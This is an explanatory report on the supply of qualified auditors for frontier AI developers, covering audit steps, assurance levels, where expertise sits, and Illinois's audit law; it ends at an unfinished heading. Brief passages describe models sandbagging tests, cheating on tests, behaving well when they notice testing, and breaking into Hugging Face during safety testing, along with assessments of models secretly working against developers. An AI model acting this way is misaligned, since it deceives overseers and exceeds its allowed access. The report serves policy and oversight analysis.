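# The supply of qualified AI auditors and the risk of rubber-stamp audits

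## What does an auditor of a frontier AI company have to do and know?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models and write their own rules for handling the risks that someone will use a model to plan a biological or cyber attack, that a thief will copy the model, or that the model will act in ways nobody intended. Most of them publish these rules as a "safety framework". Outsiders can read the frameworks but mostly cannot check whether the companies follow them, because the evidence is in source code, access logs and internal messages, which the companies have some good reasons to keep private.

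An audit is an independent examination of whether a company's claims, systems and practices meet stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion that the auditor signs. The conclusion gives readers assurance, which is justified confidence about something they cannot inspect for themselves. Accountants have long provided assurance about company accounts, and an Illinois act now extends the idea to the largest frontier developers.

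### Three ways to check one claim

Most outside scrutiny of AI so far has consisted of evaluations, which in this field usually means tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from the results beyond the specific settings of the test.

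An audit of a company can assess whether the company follows its own safety framework (compliance) or whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough for the risk (adequacy). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction.

A developer might claim that its model weights, the numbers that training produces, are safe from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the company built around it.

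A model evaluator can contribute only a little to checking whether a model's weights are secure. She could test whether the model is good enough at hacking to be worth stealing, or whether it tries to copy itself elsewhere when it gets the chance. Her tests don't cover how the weights are stored, so a model could pass every behavioural test while its weights are on a server that half the company's employees can read.

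An auditor of compliance would start from the framework, in which the company might commit to restricting access to the weights to named staff and logging every copy. Homewood and colleagues describe how to turn such a commitment into "controls", measures that either exist or don't, and then test a random set of them. So the auditor compares the access list with the current staff list, traces a few log entries back to the people who made them, and watches an engineer handle a request for access. She may well find a former employee whose account still works. But this kind of audit won't reveal that a commitment is too weak. If the company committed only to keeping out ordinary criminals, and does so, it complies even if a foreign intelligence service could take the weights within a week.

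In an adequacy audit, the auditor works out who would want the company's model weights, how much they would spend to get them, and whether the measures in the framework would stop them. An auditor who works from documents alone can find the framework excellent and never learn that nobody carries it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scores companies' published frameworks against a list of criteria. One company earned 50% on replication by third parties because it undertook to publish evaluation materials and consult experts but did not commit to letting outsiders reproduce or audit the results. That score reflects the framework's wording, and the company's actual practice could be better or worse.

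In the fullest proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to judge its systems and practices against outside standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They warn that a company can defend its public product well but leave the storage for its model weights exposed, so an auditor who examines only the product will badly underestimate the danger. They note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

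### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with a contract that sets which risks and systems the auditor will examine and which criteria apply. Setting the scope is hard because a developer runs many models at once, including research versions, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything on sale. An auditor who examines only the flagship model can reach conclusions that don't hold for the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they learn more. They also found no accepted set of criteria detailed enough to audit against. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit.

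The auditor also needs access to the model and the organisation. With "black-box" access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. "White-box" access includes the weights and internal workings, and "grey-box" access lies somewhere between. For access to the organisation, Homewood and colleagues sort the material into four tiers: structural (organisation charts, board minutes), procedural (process documents, internal reports), operational (staff interviews, walking through a task with the person who does it) and technical (system logs, evaluation results, the model itself). Each further tier supports firmer findings but puts more secrets at risk, so the usual precautions are document rooms on company premises, monitored laptops and confidentiality agreements.

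Auditors gather evidence by reading documents, interviewing employees and re-running tests. Few can repeat every test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, advises assessors to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a danger threshold. It adds that replication often reveals scoring errors or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. The auditor should also confirm that the model under test is the one customers get. In interviews, employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements, or want to protect their pay.

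In the analysis, the auditor asks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. For example, a company might infer that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon because it scores poorly on a test of knowledge about pathogens. The auditor has to check whether the test measures the ability to make weapons or just general microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum uses this as a standard example of what a reviewer must catch. Another is "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

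The company then responds to a draft. It may correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. It may also press for gentler language, so Brundage and colleagues want its objections and how the auditor dealt with them on the record, and arbitration where the two sides cannot agree.

The auditor signs a report that sets out the scope, anything left out and why (including any refusal of access), the level of confidence, the conclusions, the reasoning, and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which results improved once lead auditors had to sign.

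The board, senior executives and in some cases a regulator receive the whole report. The public gets a summary, which the company can write if the auditor attests that it is fair. This would be more than some established schemes offer. Technology companies commonly advertise a security certificate such as ISO 27001 but show the audit report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. A summary can go out of date within days if the company changes a model's filters or gives it new tools, so the auditor has to state the conditions under which the conclusion holds.

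### The skills, and who has them

These steps require an unusual mix of expertise. Someone must know model evaluation, including how to design a test that measures what it is meant to measure and how to draw out the most a model can do. Someone must know AI safety research well enough to recognise when a model is behaving well because it is being tested. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists this kind of knowledge among the things an evaluator needs. Information security expertise is also needed, and matters most for the claim about weights. Biologists and offensive hackers must judge whether an answer from the model would really help an attacker. Governance experts must be able to find out who can stop a release and whether that person has ever done so. Someone must also know audit method, which means sampling, tracing statements to their evidence, managing conflicts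 of interest and writing a conclusion no stronger than the audit file supports.

People learn these things in different careers. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm on AI expertise, risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and the handling of sensitive information, and rated none high on all five. Only evaluation firms, such as Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were rated high on AI expertise, but they were rated low on compliance reviews because they had never done one. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) were rated low on AI expertise and high on everything else. Security auditors handle sensitive information well but know little about frontier models. Law firms know how to run an internal investigation, and specialist AI audit firms mostly examine products built on other companies' models.

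The ratings are judgements made in May 2025 by authors whose employers include METR. METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so its "low" rating may be out of date. The broad pattern still looks right, and it follows from how people train. Accountants have had no reason to learn how language models fail, and until recently machine learning researchers had no reason to learn audit sampling.

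Dividing an audit among a team of specialists helps, but only up to a point. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* would leave security audits to cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies. Brundage and colleagues want a single lead auditor to coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. But a lead auditor who cannot judge the biologist's work has to take it on trust, and when several firms share an audit, it can be hard to tell who was responsible for a mistake.

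### How much confidence an audit can support

Two audits can both conclude "we found no serious problems" after very different amounts of work. To distinguish such audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their estimates, which they call highly uncertain, and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | Cost | Readiness |
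|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with some filters off; selected documents; a few key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible; the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; safety documents and decision records; staff across departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
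| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

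At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on the company's own account of how it stores its model weights. At AAL-2, she checks a sample of the controls and will probably notice sloppiness, but she still assumes that the rest resemble the sample and that nobody is lying to her. An AAL-3 auditor verifies every important part of the security arrangements and continues monitoring them for years. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company is actively trying to cheat, and borrows methods from the verification of arms control treaties. This standard is ambitious because a person can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

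Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer, and think the few with the most advanced models should aim for AAL-2 soon. Several members of the group work for organisations that would get this auditing work, which is a reason to treat the recommendation with some care. Their descriptions of what each level can and cannot detect are still useful.

AI companies have begun giving auditors more access since January. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of an employee. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look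 independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the partners credible, but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. The access ITPro lists would look like AAL-2 on its own, but given these limits I would put the agreements somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

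### What makes an audit a rubber stamp

A rubber-stamp audit is one that would have approved the company whatever the facts. Approval is informative only to the extent that a company with poor protections would have had trouble getting it. As a hypothetical example, suppose you think it 70% likely that a company protects its weights well. Approval from an auditor who approves every company leaves your estimate at 70%. Approval from an auditor who approves 95% of the companies that protect their weights well and 30% of those that don't raises it to about 88%.

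By this definition, a limited audit need not be a rubber stamp. Suppose an AAL-1 auditor reports that three weeks of testing through the public interface found no dangerous hacking ability. That report is informative as long as the tests could have found such ability and the auditor does not present the result as a verdict on the whole company.

Audits become rubber stamps for four main reasons. The first is incompetence, as when an auditor reads a description of the encryption around the model weights and approves it without being able to tell whether it would stop anyone. The second is lack of access. Even a competent auditor can go wrong by drawing a general conclusion from documents and interviewees the company picked. The third is narrow scope, which is harder to spot because every sentence in the report may be true. If the company invites an audit of only its public product, the product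 can pass without the auditor examining the weights. The fourth is a vague framework, which can narrow the scope even if the company doesn't request it. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews become box-ticking when the commitments would fit almost any behaviour.

The last cause is the auditor's wish to please the company it audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, pointed out to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. Under the auditee-pays model, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose the next contract. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and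 if an analyst doubted that a package deserved the top grade, the bank could take it to a more obliging competitor. The agencies had this problem even though they had government certification and plenty of people who understood loans.

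## Where do the people with these skills work now?

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier AI systems work for the companies that build them. Some officials see this as a reason to let the companies police themselves. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports one White House official's view that the companies have the most expertise in AI and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires.

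Nobody seems to have counted these researchers, so the claim rests on impressions. It also lumps together skills held by people who work in very different places. It holds up fairly well for judging whether a model is dangerous, but poorly for checking who can log in to the server that stores it.

### The developers' own teams

AI developers employ safety and security teams that run the tests outsiders would like to repeat. These teams work with unreleased models and training records every day, and when a result looks odd, they can directly ask the engineer who built the system. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) puts the total workforce of the leading developers in the thousands. Public figures for how many of those people work on safety or security are hard to find, so any estimate of the developers' share of the expertise is partly a guess.

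Insiders lack independence, and they can get into trouble for talking to outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

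### Specialist evaluators

METR is the best-documented outside evaluator. Beth Barnes founded it alone in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that it had 20 staff in March 2024. By October 2026 it had just under 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. In November METR listed 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

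METR's money has grown much faster than its staff. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million from a group of donors (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, METR, 2024). Its tax filing for that year, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows $13.6 million in revenue and $8.2 million in spending. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, more than eight times its 2024 spending. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide.

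Money is probably no longer METR's main constraint. Six of its people now have desks and company laptops at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That is roughly an eighth of the organisation, and METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI as well.

Comparable totals for Apollo Research, Transluce and the security company Irregular are hard to find. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Goodfire is sending specialists in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, so it needs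 Anthropic's approval to publish.

For-profit evaluators can hire quickly. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced $40 million of investment in August. But Vals mostly builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries, because that is what its customers want to know. Its growth is therefore weak evidence about the supply of people who can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

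All of these groups depend on what the labs let them see and for how long. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that testers sometimes get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection with other testers, and its usage cap means they run out of queries before they finish testing. Good tests are also getting expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request to build a harder hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

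Small evaluators also have to protect themselves from hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The more secrets the labs share with a 50-person nonprofit, the more attractive it becomes to the thieves who already target the labs.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that promotes audits and works on standards for them. Miles Brundage co-founded it in 2025 after seven years at OpenAI and launched it publicly in January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. That target is about $460,000 per person per year with all costs included, which suggests this expertise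 is expensive even at a nonprofit. AVERI plans a few pilot audits but does not intend to become an audit firm.

AVERI's funders include the charities Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, an AI insurance company, and some current and former lab employees below executive rank. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money and that five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered free use of their models. So even the institute set up to stop AI companies from checking their own work gets its founder, some of its donations and possibly some of its computing from the industry, which would be hard to avoid in a field this small.

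### Government institutes

The largest group outside the labs with a published headcount works for the British government. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026, nearly two years of its present funding. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records that the chancellor announced the same sum in his Budget.

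Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it sees unreleased models because the companies agree to show them. It has used that access to find several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic listed in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Those documents list none found by its American counterpart.

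That counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until recently. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, while Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both can be right, because CAISSI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, and Transformer counts half of it in this year's funding.

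CAISSI has problems besides money. In April the White House removed CAISSI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and as of November CAISSI had no permanent head. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its model assessments. In October it was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials there might soften findings to suit the industry, though others thought being closer to the president could bring more funding.

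It isn't clear how much testing CAISSI did during this period. Transformer's sources say it carried on as before. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, passes on reports that CAISSI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model and could not communicate with other agencies. Either way, nobody may publish the tests, so they give the public no assurance.

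Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but less than a third as many staff as the UK institute. Congressman Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million, though he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

The EU AI Office in Brussels has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, according to Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Founders Pledge describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two nonprofits that help fill the gap. It is asking for donations, so it has reason to stress the need. But METR also has a contract to advise the Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, which suggests that the regulator draws on the same few nonprofits as everyone else.

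### Accounting, consulting and security firms

The Big Four accounting firms alone employ hundreds of thousands of people, and the market for security testing and certification is long established, with many firms. But the ratings by Homewood and colleagues showed that the Big Four lack knowledge of AI. Most of these firms have never had access to a frontier model with its filters off, or needed it for their work.

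Consulting firms are starting to get that experience. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, are to work inside Anthropic, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this directly, but has said it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes insecure software. This is a useful objection of the kind a security tester would raise, and it suggests that these firms can contribute more than paperwork.

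### Universities

Academics are good at asking whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent told to book a flight. Older methods checked only whether it booked the right one. An agent could make a huge mistake along the way and still pass that check, and the evaluator would miss the mistake unless she examined every step.

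Universities lack models and computing power. According to Hatheway, academics who stay at universities rely on partnerships with companies for computing power, and this shapes which questions they ask. An academic can show that a published test is flawed but usually can't find out whether the company relied on it when deciding to release a model.

### Why the expertise gathers in the labs

The first cause is that people learn to judge models by working with them, and the labs have the models, including versions that never go on sale. Some of the most important evidence also appears before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the software platform Hugging Face during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that a capable model with bad aims would do its damage during training or internal tests, so a check just before public launch comes too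 late. An evaluator who gets access to each model only a few days before launch gets little practice at spotting such trouble early. Even METR's new access at Anthropic, the widest any outsider has reported so far, excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models.

Computing power is also concentrated. Hatheway estimates that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned. A thorough test may require running a model thousands of times on long tasks, which a lab that owns the machines can do at cost. METR and AVERI rely partly on free access from the developers, and the UK institute is unusual in having a large public supply of computing power.

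The evidence on pay is patchy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the people the government needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. Kahn writes that people with the right mix of technical and governance knowledge often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. The best-paid person listed in METR's tax filing earned about $270,000 in 2024, including pay from related organisations. Hardly anyone doubts that the labs pay more, but the gap is hard to measure because they don't file anything comparable for their researchers and pay them partly in shares.

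Pay doesn't fully explain where these people work. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates and new hires from top PhD programmes. Some people will accept less money to do this work, at least when the alternative to a lab is well funded and respected. A government office with a vacant directorship and a ban on publishing will find it harder to recruit them, whatever salary it offers.

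Hatheway says that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, whereas a decade ago universities led the field. That share covers every private employer, including banks, chip designers and start-ups, so the frontier labs hire only some of these graduates, and their safety teams hire fewer still. Most people with a doctorate in AI have also never tried to find out whether a model is hiding something. The figure is therefore better evidence that universities are losing researchers than that the labs have hired all the potential auditors.

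Finally, some of the knowledge can only be learned by working at a lab, such as which logs exist, who really decides on a release, and what a rushed safety test looks like. Brundage described the lab employees who donate to AVERI as people who "know where the bodies are buried". The outside bodies are also led partly by people with lab experience, since the founders of METR and AVERI and much of the UK institute's scientific leadership came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

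People move both ways between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, then became head of AI safety at the US centre, and by September 2026 had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Around the same time, an Anthropic employee left for METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit. This makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid, and a few departures can noticeably change where the expertise is. Barnes needed only three years at OpenAI before starting METR, so the apprenticeship is short compared with a surgeon's or an actuary's.

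### What has changed since 2024

A few years ago, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked companies and others how to hold AI developers to account. Anthropic replied that talent for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, "currently resides within private AI labs". NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) cited this remark as evidence that there were too few people to evaluate AI systems. It favoured more federal support for independent auditing, through options such as education funding and government hiring.

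The remark is out of date as of late 2026. METR has more than doubled its staff since the remark was made, and the UK government employs over 100 technical people for this kind of work. Outside evaluators also now have agreements to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Private donors and British taxpayers paid for most of this growth. The US federal government, to which NTIA addressed its advice, gives its own centre the same amount of money as in 2024.

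The outside pool is still tiny. METR's staff, the UK institute's technical staff, Vals AI and AVERI's planned team add up to roughly 200 people. That total leaves out Apollo, Transluce, CAISSI and others, but it includes administrators, as well as benchmark builders who may never have examined a model for danger. The number who could lead the hardest part of an audit must be much smaller.

### Which skills are scarce outside the labs?

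The labs' advantage varies a lot across the kinds of work an audit requires. The table leaves out CAISSI, whose staff have some of these skills but cannot publish what they find. "Alignment" here means how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

| Work in the audit | Who can do it outside the labs | Supply | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking security controls, such as access lists and logs | Security testers, certification firms, the Big Four | Plentiful | Familiarity with how labs train and store models |
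| Tracing decisions through governance records | Accounting and law firms | Plentiful | Enough knowledge of AI to see which decisions mattered |
| Judging dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking | SecureBio, METR, the UK institute | Scarce | Time with unreleased and unfiltered models |
| Judging a model's alignment | METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, the UK institute | Very scarce | Training records, and reliable methods |

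An ordinary security auditor can check whether a former employee's account still opens the folder with the model weights. She would need a few weeks to learn her way around a lab, and might struggle to say whether the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service, but she doesn't need to have trained a language model. The claim that only the labs have the expertise is wrong for this part of an audit, which covers much of what labs promise in their safety frameworks.

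Many biologists and professional hackers who could help test models for dangerous capabilities work outside the labs. They know better than most AI researchers what would help an attacker, but few know how to get the most out of a model, and fewer have used one with the safeguards removed. Pairing them with evaluators would help a good deal if the labs gave them access to such models and enough time to test them.

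Alignment is the hardest area, and the labs are short of expertise in it too. AI companies and outside evaluators both told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers have yet to work out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well, and that results get less accurate as systems grow more complex. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models cheat on tests more than they used to and are getting better at noticing when they are being tested. Lab researchers have better data on these problems than anyone else, but they don't have a dependable method that an auditor could use, so even an audit firm that hired all of them couldn't confidently certify that a model is aligned.

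Brundage proposes to address the shortage with what he called "dream teams". He told Kahn that a team might combine people from an existing audit firm, a company that tests computer security by breaking in, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. Such a team could choose from many accountants and security testers, but it would have to compete for the few dozen people who could fill the AI safety role, some of whom already work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

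## Which laws and promises call for audits, and from when?

Illinois is so far the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, starting on 1 January 2028. California has made rules for AI auditors without requiring anyone to use one. The European Union asks for outside tests of models, which is less than an audit of the company. Other demand comes from a study in Virginia and promises that carry no legal penalty.

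| Source | What it asks for | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers hire an auditor every year | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
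| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for recognised auditors; using one is voluntary | Criteria due 1 May 2027 | An auditor can lose its recognition |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies the licensing of auditors | Bill possible in early 2027 | None |
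| White House accord | Six companies accept outside auditors | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Outside evaluators work inside the companies | October and November 2026 | None |

### The audit duty in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law firm Hunton reports that the bill had votes from both parties and support from safety advocates and industry. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, notes in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* that the Act's audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York, the two states that had already passed safety laws for frontier developers.

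The duty applies to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a lab that belongs to a large company such as Google meets the revenue condition even if its own revenue is lower. A company that first meets both conditions after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

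The Act sets no deadline for the first report. A developer must hire an auditor each year from 2028 and publish the results within 30 days of receiving them, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. An auditor who began work on 1 January 2028 would have little Illinois compliance to examine, because the state's requirement to write and follow a safety framework takes effect that day. The auditor could still examine older records, because California already requires large developers to publish frameworks.

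#### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, give the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three kinds of incident: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

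This audit mainly checks compliance. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, and the use of third parties to assess risks. But the Illinois General Assembly set no minimum for any of them, so a company can comply by following a weak framework. The framework must also explain how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model. The auditor can check that the review took place, but the Act doesn't clearly require her to judge whether its conclusion was right.

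The ban on misleading statements may broaden the audit, because it is part of Section 10 and an auditor of compliance with the whole section has to consider it. If a developer announces that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, the auditor needs someone who can judge the model, or at least the company's tests of it, to find out whether the statement is misleading. A statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is lawful even if it turns out to be wrong, so the auditor could check only whether the company had decent evidence. Even that takes some of the biological and AI expertise that is scarce outside the labs. It is uncertain whether auditors will read their task this broadly, and an auditor who charges less has an obvious reason to read it more narrowly.

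#### Who may do it

The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" and to have employed or contracted "individuals who possess technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". The audit must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Brundage and colleagues found that nobody has yet written criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to audit against. For now, therefore, this last requirement mostly means following general audit methods.

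A large accounting firm could probably meet the standard by hiring a few former lab researchers as contractors. The Act doesn't specify how many such people the firm needs, how long they must have worked in the field, or whether they must take part in the audit. It also doesn't name anyone to whom the auditor must demonstrate its competence. In practice, the developer judges the auditor's competence when it signs the contract, and the state could object afterwards.

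The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares in the developer would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract for other work would. This matters for a firm like Accenture, which Anthropic already pays to test safeguards. The rule applies to the auditing organisation and doesn't separately bar staff members who own shares in the developer. Instead, the report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. The Act imposes no cooling-off period on people who recently worked for the developer.

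#### What the auditor sees and publishes

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can insist that she read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The wording is unclear on whether "materials" include the model itself, and it doesn't mention interviews with staff. An auditor could claim that she needs both, or avoid a dispute by working from documents alone.

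The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess its internal controls in detail. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow.

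The report that state officials have a right to see on request is also redacted. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the Act does not clearly give them a right to demand one. An official who suspects a careless audit may therefore have to start from a copy that the audited company has edited.

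#### What happens if the audit is missing or bad

A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at AAL-2, the second of their four assurance levels, to cost about the same amount. A developer that considered only the money would therefore gain little by complying in the first year, though a violation would also bring publicity and expose it to the higher penalty next time.

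The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so an honest report of a serious deviation gives the Attorney General initial evidence for a case. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor, and it creates no licence or register for auditors and no board that could inspect their work or bar them. Starting in 2027, the state will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but it will not list the firms that audit them. Any auditor who does poor work could face a claim under ordinary contract law, and an accountant might also answer to her profession's regulator, but a machine learning researcher has no professional body that could expel her.

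### California's rules for auditors

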